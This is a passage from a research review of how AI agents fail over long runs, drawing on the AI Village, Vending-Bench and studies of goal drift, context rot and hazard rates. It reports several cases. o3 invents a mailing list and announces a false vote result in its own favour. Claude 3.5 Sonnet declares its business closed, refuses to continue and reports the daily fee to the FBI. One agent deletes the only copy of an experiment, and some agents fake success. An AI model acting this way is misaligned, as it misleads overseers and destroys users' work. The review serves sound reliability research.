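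Yu and colleagues also removed the promoting agent halfway through some runs, and acceptance among the remaining agents changed by less than one percentage point. This is strong evidence that a false belief can outlast its source, although they tested only two small models. The agents in the Village could likewise keep believing in the list without o3 continuing to invent it, because they had their own notes about it.

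The experiment also compared ways of correcting the agents. With no defence, 84% accepted the false claim. This fell to 80% with a general reminder to think independently, 57% with added articles that refuted the claim, and 28% with a correction sent to every agent. The Village agents had also resisted people's corrections for days. Adam's message to all of them resembled the most effective method, although it is unclear from the accounts whether it ended the search.

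How far an error spreads can also depend on which agent makes it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice in one agent's instructions in each of six software frameworks for teams of agents. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. In LangGraph, one of two frameworks where a coordinator directs the other agents, an error that started with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached less than 10% of it. Agents have good reason to trust their instructions, so these figures may overstate how far an ordinary hallucination would spread. Still, o3 habitually put itself in charge of the Village's projects, which gave its invented claims a better chance of spreading.

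*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) notes that later agents may soften or correct a false claim as well as amplify it. In the Village, Sonnet 3.7 corrected a false claim by o3. Viewers had encouraged the agents to hold a public vote on o3's leadership, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Tekofsky reports that Sonnet 3.7 looked up the votes and found that nine of the thirteen were against o3, which then gave up the position.

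### What starts a false story and what keeps it going

A missing detail and a model inclined to invent one are enough to produce the first false statement. The Village agents had no mailing list, endorsements or user numbers, and each would have helped them reach their goal. Agents with fresh memories invented placeholders, and others began exaggerating within ten emails, so nothing about how these stories began suggests a process that appears only in long runs. Hallucination explains most of these false statements, but a complete list of known weaknesses would also need to include deliberate fabrication.

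The statement persists only if it reaches later prompts without any sign that it is doubtful. It can get there through an agent's own notes or through messages from other agents that believe it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a claim seems more credible as more agents repeat it, and argues for treating hallucination as a problem of how claims spread as well as how they are generated. The contact list fits that description. After o3 invented it, the other agents could keep repeating the story because they believed their notes, without hallucinating anything further.

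The story also has to escape any check that the agents would accept. o3's false election result did not, because a colleague could count the votes. The contact list was much harder to disprove, because a failed search could equally mean that the file was lost or that it had never existed. In the Heifer case, Opus 4.1 had a good check in its own notes but did not act on it.

An invented narrative can therefore involve a process separate from hallucination, but the process doesn't require a long run. Yu and colleagues produced it in ten rounds, and a tester could write the essential notes and messages for the contact list on a single page. The length of the run mainly determined how much time the agents wasted. Under the strict version of the cause test, this is therefore an old kind of failure, though tests of a single model without memory would miss it.

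The Heifer emails are a less certain case, because the agents kept adding to the story. Researchers could replay that campaign after deleting the claim of social proof from every agent's notes and from the chat. If the agents soon invented other endorsements, as they did when promoting the game, their tendency to exaggerate would matter more than the shared story. If their emails stayed accurate, the more likely cause would be Sonnet 4.5's misreading and the memory that preserved it.

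## Goal abandonment

An agent can stop pursuing its goal while still working hard. In the AI Village, o3 spent whole days on spreadsheets that had little to do with its assignment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro despaired because it thought its computer was broken. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that its business had closed and refused to carry on. These patterns can be called displacement, despair and declared closure. A score would not distinguish them, even though o3 acknowledged its goal and did something else, Gemini thought it couldn't reach its goal, and Sonnet thought it no longer had a business to run.

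### Displacement

In August 2025, the Village organisers asked seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week. Their opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), mentioned that the agents had started collecting environmental data during a break, and told them to focus on the new goal and update their memory. According to AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, o3 added the goal to its notes but left the old to-do items about an "environment matrix" spreadsheet it believed it had worked on. It spent five days searching its browser history and Google Drive for the spreadsheet, which probably never existed, and always reported that the file was about to appear.

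The organisers noticed on the first day and told o3 to follow the goal. It played the number puzzle 2048 for one session, promised to continue, and then went back to spreadsheets. o3 still had its instruction in the system prompt, and the organisers had just repeated it, so this fits the definition of weak instruction following. But the old to-do items also read like instructions, and o3 apparently treated them as current.

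Stale notes can't be the whole explanation, because o3 behaved similarly under other goals. In a contest to run the most profitable merchandise store, it didn't open a store for the first few days and gave the other agents largely hallucinated technical support. When the agents had to test themselves on benchmarks, it called itself the custodian of the master scoresheet. Tekofsky reports that it logged bugs in a spreadsheet during most of the goals that agents pursued individually. However, o3's notes could have carried a role over from one contest to the next.

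The evidence about GPT-5 is weaker. AI Village says both models neglected their goals for spreadsheets "for weeks on end", but in the five-day games week GPT-5 spent only a day and a half on a spreadsheet, which was a scoresheet for the contest. It spent the rest of the week playing Minesweeper badly. A later model, GPT-5.4, had a different distraction. During a fundraiser it repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new tasks.

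### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have reproduced something close to displacement under controlled conditions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Only the high-emission stocks earned much, so an agent could not both minimise emissions and maximise profit. Each step represented one quarter of trading.

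In one condition, news articles and emails argued for the competing aim without ever instructing the agent to change its goal. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The main drift score compares each test with a baseline run:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same share in the test. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A separate score measures whether the agent fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

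When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted under pressure. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. The longer agents had pursued a temporary goal, the more they drifted when they had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest condition it often failed to sell the ones it already held.

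Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so the distance between the system prompt and the agent's latest action was not the main cause. When they emptied the context but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase. They concluded that the agents were imitating their own earlier actions.

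A third manipulation supports this less strongly. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. But an agent that copies the strings cannot use its trading tools, so it is scored as drifting, which is a different failure from chasing profit. They call this result only suggestive.

Newer models resist pressure better but can still pick up drift from their context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. The effect depends on the task, since most models recovered in a second simulation, where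 agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue.

One of their tests closely resembles o3's week of games. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal when it could reason before acting. As with o3, the system prompt contained the new goal, but most of the context was a record of work on an old one.

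Menon and colleagues also ran a short instruction-following test in which the system prompt and a user message set contradictory goals. The results predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than most models but drifted easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user message, yet it reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed. This counts against explaining displacement simply as weak instruction following, although the test measured which of two instructions a model follows, not how well it keeps to one.

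Displacement therefore doesn't need a long run, since 15 steps of earlier work can produce it. The known weaknesses don't predict that o3 would turn to spreadsheets, which looks like a habit of that particular model. Running several copies of o3 on the games goal with empty notes would show whether the habit came from the model or from its memory.

### Despair

Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble began during the merchandise contest in the summer of 2025. AI Village's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* contains the agent's account, with corrections by human editors. Gemini reported that a "Publish" button didn't respond, that a drawing program kept opening by itself, and that its files, terminal and browser had all failed. The editors found that Gemini had caused most of these problems by misclicking and filling in fields incorrectly, though the scaffold's terminal did have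 a real fault at one point.

On 9 July, Gemini published a plea for help titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the message, in which Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and denied any lack of strategy or effort. Gemini had already emailed the organisers' help desk but ignored the reply. The next day, the organisers diagnosed the misclicks and restarted its computer.

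Gemini only partly abandoned the goal. Its store opened 13 days before the contest ended, it uploaded a T-shirt with five days left, and it made four sales. In its own account, Gemini wrongly said it had rushed to list the shirt with one day left. The claim that it was trapped for two weeks therefore describes what it believed more accurately than what it produced.

AI Village suggests that Gemini's notes reinforced its belief that the software was broken. Gemini recorded each apparent bug in its memory, and so came to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. The organisers told it to assume operator error by default, and its performance improved while that advice stood at the top of its memory. After Gemini had rewritten its notes many times, the advice lost its meaning and Gemini went back to blaming the software. In the games week, it tried more than 19 games and declared most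 of them broken after making mistakes with the controls. Nobody ran a control experiment, but Gemini's improvement with the advice and relapse without it are better evidence of a cause than most Village episodes provide.

In 2026, Gemini relapsed more severely. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a manifesto in which Gemini claimed to have proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary" in its system. At the organisers' request, the other agents talked Gemini out of this belief within nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini began accepting goals again but worked no better than before, because it still misclicked and blamed bugs. The correction could remove its despair but could not fix the poor mouse control that had triggered it.

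Agents also give up in much shorter tasks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that answered difficult questions by searching the web or a document collection. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they admitted were uncertain, long before the context window was full. They did this even on questions they usually answered correctly. A detailed analysis of one model found that, among runs of similar length, those with more failed attempts ended this way more often.

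On one set of questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended inconclusively. Prompting the model to keep searching reduced this only to 57.8%, while replacing the history with a summary whenever it grew too long reduced it to 1.4%. Accuracy rose from 34% to 49%, though 42% of the runs with summaries ended without any answer. Without summaries, GLM-4.7 made only about 28 tool calls per run on these questions, so an agent can abandon its goal within a single task.

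Xia and colleagues treat the problem as long-context degradation, but the context's content mattered as well as its length. That may explain why the organisers' advice worked on Gemini for a while, whereas a plain request to continue did little for the search agents. The advice gave Gemini a reason to try again by attributing its failures to its own clicking instead.

Familiar problems mostly explain Gemini's despair. It controlled a mouse poorly, made false claims about the cause, and then treated those claims in its notes as evidence. Short tests of computer use reveal poor mouse control, though it isn't one of the four weaknesses. The months of operation gave Gemini time to elaborate its false belief and the scaffold time to gradually lose the correction.

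### Instructions that summaries drop

The loss of Gemini's advice fits a pattern that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured in coding agents. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. The rules appeared only in the first message, so they survived a compaction only if the agent's summary restated them. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule, and the tenth was missing about two.

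The agents rarely lost track of the task itself. For two models with million-token context windows, Salle and colleagues found that scores barely changed when compaction happened more often. They explain that the agents could reread their own files to see what they were building, but the rules existed only in the context being compacted. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Assume operator error" is an instruction about how to work, so it is the kind that summaries are more likely to drop.

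Other tests show larger losses. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes runs in which an agent succeeded, compacts the context partway through, and has the agent finish the task. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, finished 68.5% of the tasks, and the average was 56.7%. Some of these failures might have happened without compaction, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt.

Rewriting can also change the meaning of a note. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a social site were only repeating themselves and listed the threads to avoid. Tekofsky found that after a round of compression, the list had become a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

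Long-context degradation and weak instruction following do not explain these losses, because the instruction is no longer in the context. But a tester can observe much of the problem by asking for a single summary and checking what is missing. And summaries cannot explain displacement in the Village, where the scaffold repeats the current goal in every prompt.

### Declared closure

The breakdowns in Vending-Bench usually began with a small misunderstanding. When an agent ordered stock, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its sub-agent to put them in the machine. Sometimes the simulation didn't deliver them until later in the day, and the sub-agent reported an error. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery notice or checking again later. The agents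 instead tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent also got the failure condition wrong. It treated ten days without sales as failure, when the real condition was ten days without paying the daily fee. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team about a "critical system failure", and then gave notice that the business was closing.

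The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, which the agent mistook for theft and reported to the FBI. When the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that "no business exists to operate" and that the matter now belonged to the police. It later imitated a federal crime database and cited the laws of physics, and its last message was blank. By its own count, it still had $476 of its original $500.

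Other models reacted differently to the same kind of mistake:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of fraud. It threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- o3-mini began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text. It took no further action for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money.
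- Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

Some agents stopped pursuing their goal and just waited for the next day. o3-mini did this for long periods. When the researchers removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales did not rise, because it tended to get stuck waiting too.

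### Does long input explain the decline?

Backlund and Petersson argue that long input alone cannot explain why sales stopped. The models could accept between 100,000 and two million tokens, but in most experiments their memory held only the latest 30,000. If growing input had caused the decline, sales should have stopped while this memory was filling. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

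| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

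Across the nine models, the correlation between the day a model stopped selling and the day its memory filled is only 0.167, which Backlund and Petersson take as further evidence against the long-input explanation. But this figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's published mean and minimum net worth are identical, which suggests that its figures may come from one run instead of five.

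The higher correlation doesn't show that a full memory stops sales, either. Only eight points are left, and each is meant to be an average of five runs that often differed widely. The models also worked at different speeds, and a model that takes more actions per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days. If it tends to fail after a certain number of actions, it will also fail on an earlier day. The two columns could therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

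The timing of the failure is a poor test of the explanation. Once the memory is full, the input stays at about 30,000 tokens. If that length slightly raises the chance of failure at each step, the failure could come at any later step, and a delay of 51 days would be unsurprising. Models can also lose accuracy well before they reach their maximum input, so their ability to accept far more than 30,000 tokens is only weak evidence against the explanation.

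A more direct experiment favours the long-context explanation. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger memories. This could be chance, since each setting had only five runs, and especially since only two of those at 30,000 tokens increased the agent's net worth. A larger memory also holds more of the agent's own mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the input's length from the effect of its content.

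Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of input length and number of steps. *CORVUS* (2026) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that longer input can lower accuracy even when a model retrieves everything it needs. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes that the number of steps matters more. Nine models, mostly small or old, attempted sequences of up to 32 dependent operations, such as updating account balances. Shortening the history made success fall faster as the sequences grew, but it also removed the agents' earlier working, so the result may show only that losing information is harmful. Success fell at almost the same rate when Mittal put all the operations into a single prompt as it did in a conversation of many turns, so the decline did not depend on the number of turns.

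Mittal's models needed the values they had worked out earlier, while the search agents tested by Xia and colleagues, which did better with a shorter history, had contexts that had filled up with failed attempts. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. A vending agent's history contains both supplier details it needs and false conclusions it would do better without.

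### Why the closure lasted

A false value in an agent's record can persist even if the agent makes no further mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, process a long series of records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message stated the right number, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

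Sonnet's belief that it had closed the business resembles the altered number, since Sonnet treated it as true in every later message. But Serval's error stayed at ten, while Sonnet's story grew from a missing delivery to a federal crime. The scaffold's reminder did not help because it was only an instruction to continue the mission, with no information that the business was still open. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after it noticed a date that contradicted its story.

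Known weaknesses explain how the episode started. The agent treated an expected date as a fact and got a rule wrong, and a chatbot could make either mistake in one reply. Weak instruction following is a poor explanation for the later refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal in the trading simulation better than any other model that Arike and colleagues tested, and refusing to run a business is reasonable if the business has closed. In this case, the agent abandoned its goal because of a story it had made up.

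The escalation remains unexplained. Models tend to defend their earlier mistakes, which could explain why Sonnet refused to reconsider, but not why it decided to close the business over a late delivery. The escalation doesn't seem to require a long run either, since the agent gave notice of closure by message 245 and wrote to the FBI by message 359. Researchers could replay the run from just before the closure notice, correcting the ten-day rule in some copies, adding the real delivery email in others, and making both changes in a third set. If correcting the rule alone kept the business open, the misread deadline would explain most of the escalation. If some copies with both changes still closed the business, the cause would have to be something else in the agent's history or the model itself.

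## Whether short tests predict failures in long runs

Many of the failures in the shop, the Village and Vending-Bench began with a mistake a model could make in a single reply. If long runs only repeat such mistakes, the rate of these mistakes in short tests should predict how often long runs fail.

### Errors that compound

The simplest reductive model assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, that no step affects another, and that one failure ends the run. An agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps then completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, and half of all runs have failed by step 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula:

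H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance of success at each step, and H is the number of steps after which a share s of runs still has no error. When s is 0.5, H is 69 if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. An improvement that hardly shows in a short test can therefore make error-free runs ten times longer.

If the error rate rises during a run, fewer runs will finish than the model predicts. For example, if the rate doubles to 2% after step 50, only 22% of runs complete 100 steps, while a tester who had watched only the first 50 steps would have forecast 37%. The shortfall would show that something had changed during the run, but not what.

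Even if every message carried the same risk of a fatal error, a handful of short tests would not be enough to predict failures in long runs. A Vending-Bench run lasts up to 2,000 messages. For half of such runs to finish without a fatal error, the agent could average no more than about one fatal error per 2,900 messages. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, a tester would need to see about 8,600 messages without a fatal error, which is more than 170 tests of 50 messages each.

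The assumption that one failure ends the run is also too strict for most agents. Claudius made bad sales and carried on trading. A forecast therefore needs the rate of mistakes that an agent doesn't recover from, and a short test may end too early to measure it.

### Half-lives and hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. In the simple model it stays at 1%. If it rose during a run, later steps would be riskier than earlier ones, and if it fell, they would be safer.

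Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far) explains how agents' success declines on longer tasks. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured or estimated how long people take to do them. METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the hazard rate per minute of human working time is constant, this horizon is a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

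Ord found that this model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, which is close to the reductive view. However, a constant hazard rate implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. METR found it to be between a sixth and a quarter of the half-life.

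In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the hypothesis. A re-analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and λ sets the overall time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% if the hazard rate were constant. A person with the same success rate at one hour would complete about 41%.

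If agents become safer as a task goes on, failures that build up over a long run should be rare, at least in tasks of this kind. But Ord had already noted in a footnote to his first paper that mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the hazard rate seem to fall when it is constant in every task. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 5%. The average risk starts at 3%. After 50 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so most surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average has dropped to about 1.5%.

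*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem affects the curves fitted to METR's data. A curve with a falling hazard rate could come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or even rises. Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish these cases. If an agent solves some tasks every time and fails others every time, differences between tasks probably explain much of the apparent fall in hazard.

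Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls within a task. A comparison of attempts made at separate times suggested that it rises for the five most capable models in METR's first data release and for three of the five models that Zhao could check this way in the second. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people instead of estimating the time, the evidence supported a rise for only three of five models in the first release and none of ten in the second. Concluding that the rate rises also requires several assumptions, including that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

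Even a constant hazard rate would not rule out new causes of failure in long runs, because the rate includes failures from all causes. Suppose an agent's setup mistakes fall from 1% per step to zero as it learns its environment, while the chance that a rewritten note misleads it rises from zero to 1%. If the two changes cancel out, the total stays at 1%, although every late failure comes from a cause that was absent at the start. A new cause could also have a constant rate. In the AI Village, for instance, an agent might run the same small risk of losing something essential each time it rewrites its notes.

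A rising hazard rate would be equally ambiguous, since ordinary long-context degradation could cause it. METR also measures task length in human working time rather than agent steps, and each task ends in success or failure. Its data give little indication of what an agent running a shop will do in its fourth week.

### Length or the model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks by making each step almost trivial. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and had nothing to plan, so the researchers could attribute its errors to a failure to carry out the instructions correctly.

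All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake carried forward could not by itself explain the decline.

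Accuracy could have fallen over the run because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers they had written. When this history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. When they put more wrong answers into a history with the same number of turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model errs more often because its own earlier errors are in its context. They suggest this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and another error is a likely continuation after a series of errors.

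Larger models did better on long tasks but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the errors in their history and could carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

The simple model doesn't hold under self-conditioning, because one error makes the next more likely. A short test whose prompt contains no errors will overestimate how well some models do later in a run. But Sinha and colleagues produced self-conditioning without a long run, by writing a history that contained errors. It is therefore an old kind of failure under the strict cause test, although a tester has to think of including errors to find it.

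The result fits the experiments on goal drift, in which agents imitated their own earlier trades and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to a new goal only when it could reason first. But reasoning does not prevent every failure. o3 also reasons before it acts, and it still spent days looking for a mailing list it had invented. A model can check a sum against the numbers in its prompt, but o3's prompt may have contained nothing that showed the list was imaginary.

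### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested whether a step becomes harder when it belongs to a longer task. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference between the two versions on those 24 steps had to come from the rest of the longer task.

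In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In the longer task, the model was also much less reliable in the second half than in the first. If both halves had been equally reliable, the share of attempts with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

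Zhao ran another experiment to find the cause. Putting longer lists in the prompt, while still asking for 24 results, lowered the share of correct attempts by about 11.5 percentage points. Asking for 48 results instead of 24, with the longer lists in both cases, lowered it by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its failure rate returned to roughly that of a short task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop, and longer lists accounted for about half of it.

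A short test would therefore have overstated both models' performance, even on steps that it included. The main cause appears to be long-context degradation, but the longer lists added only 144 tokens, far fewer than researchers usually study. Longer lists also led the model to write more reasoning, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the added length from the effect of the extra reasoning. Both models reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. However, neither model was tested as an agent, and the task was a sequence of sums with no customers or tools.

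These results also undermine Zhao's reading of METR's data. If the opening steps of longer tasks are harder, success will fall faster with task length than the extra steps alone would explain. This can make the hazard rate appear to rise during a task even when it doesn't.

### How the kinds of failure change with length

If long runs produced new kinds of failure, the mix of failures should change as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues looked for this change in their lengthened tasks. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so that repeated failed clicks would not make an easy task count as long.

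The steepest declines came in a simulation with two robot arms and some coloured cubes. The success rate of the GPT-5 models fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. A constant error rate can't easily explain this, because it would have left success at about 86%, 74% and 54% even if each increase had doubled the work.

However, the model wrote the complete plan in one reply, and the simulator then carried it out, so this collapse did not happen during a long run. A tester could reproduce the failure with a single prompt if the prompt described a long enough task. Short tests can therefore miss a failure because their tasks are too simple, even when the number of replies makes no difference.

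Wang and colleagues say that planning and memory failures make up a growing share of failures as tasks get longer, but their published breakdowns don't show this because they compare domains and models, not task lengths. Planning errors made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's, but the researchers class planning as a problem that short tasks also reveal. Memory limits, which they class as mainly a long-task problem, caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2% of Claude's. This large difference suggests that task length alone doesn't cause memory failures.

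*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* classifies individual mistakes rather than whole runs. The researchers collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 involved tasks in a computer terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 biological data. Human annotators identified the first mistake in each run, and the terminal and software runs also had labels marking every step as right or wrong. The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro then assigned each of the 6,967 mistakes to one of 88 types in ten families and labeled whether it arose independently or followed from an earlier mistake.

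Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, accounted for 45% of the mistakes, poor planning for 24%, and memory failures for only 1.2%. Most of the faulty actions followed from earlier mistakes, but about 70% of the reasoning errors did not. An invalid command late in a run may therefore result from a false belief that the agent formed many steps earlier.

The mix of mistakes changed little between the beginning and end of a run. Faulty actions made up 41% of mistakes in the first third, 48% in the middle and 45% in the last. Problems with tools and setup fell from 14% to about 3%. Stopping at the wrong time (about 6%) and failing to check the work properly (about 4%) appeared only late in the run.

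The researchers say that only long runs produce these late failures. But they divided each run into thirds of its own length, so even a ten-step run has a last third, and an agent usually declares its work finished near the end of a run of any length. The figures better support the reductive view, because most late mistakes belonged to the same families as those at the start.

The two studies report very different rates of errors that build on earlier errors. Wang and colleagues found such errors only in operating-system tasks, where they caused 0.1% of failures. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, they made up 61% of the mistakes in the last third of a run. Part of the difference may come from the counting method. Wang and colleagues labelled each failed run by its main cause, while *Locating Hidden Failures* recorded whether each mistake, whatever its type, had an earlier source.

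### Could a fixed list reveal a new failure?

*Locating Hidden Failures* classifies mistakes using a list of 88 types that was meant to be exhaustive. A list fixed in advance can reveal a new category only through mistakes that fit none of its types. Here, 48 mistakes, or 0.7% of the total, fit none. The paper examines such mistakes separately, which is how it found the agents that faked success.

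However, the types are so broad that any failure is likely to fit one of them. The list includes "hallucinated facts", which could cover Claudius's blazer, and "false memory of step", which could cover its conversation with Sarah. o3's spreadsheets would fit "drifted off task", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's closed business would fit "gave up too early". The list has no type for an agent that is wrong about what it is, but a judge looking for the nearest match would probably still assign such a case to one of the types. Wang and colleagues report that every failure they annotated fitted their seven categories. Categories as broad as "false assumption" would probably have covered every failure even if some were new.

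Both lists also classify failures largely by their symptoms. If weeks of rewritten notes caused an agent to use the wrong file, the mistake would count as a wrong target, just as it would in the first minute of a test. A fixed list can therefore reveal an unfamiliar symptom, but it may miss a new cause when the symptom is familiar.

One of the ten types that remained empty was "misplaced blame", in which an agent blames its environment for its own failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for months in the AI Village, where it mistook its own misclicks for bugs. The researchers had anticipated this failure, but their judge found no examples among 6,967 mistakes. It may have put some cases under a similar type, such as "misattributed cause", since the two AI judges often disagreed about specific types. The benchmark tasks may also have given agents little occasion to keep blaming their environment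 over a long period.

Both studies used tasks with fixed instructions and a definite end. The runs in *Locating Hidden Failures* had at most 200 steps. The agents had no customers to please and no notes from the previous month. The results are good evidence about long assigned tasks, but they can't show how often identity confusion or an invented narrative occurs when an agent pursues an open-ended goal for weeks.

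Set tasks can still reveal failures that an ordinary score would miss. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. Many occurred late in long runs, when agents were running short of space. A short test seldom fills a disk, but a tester who knew about the problem could start the test with a full disk.

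### Tests with more than one agent

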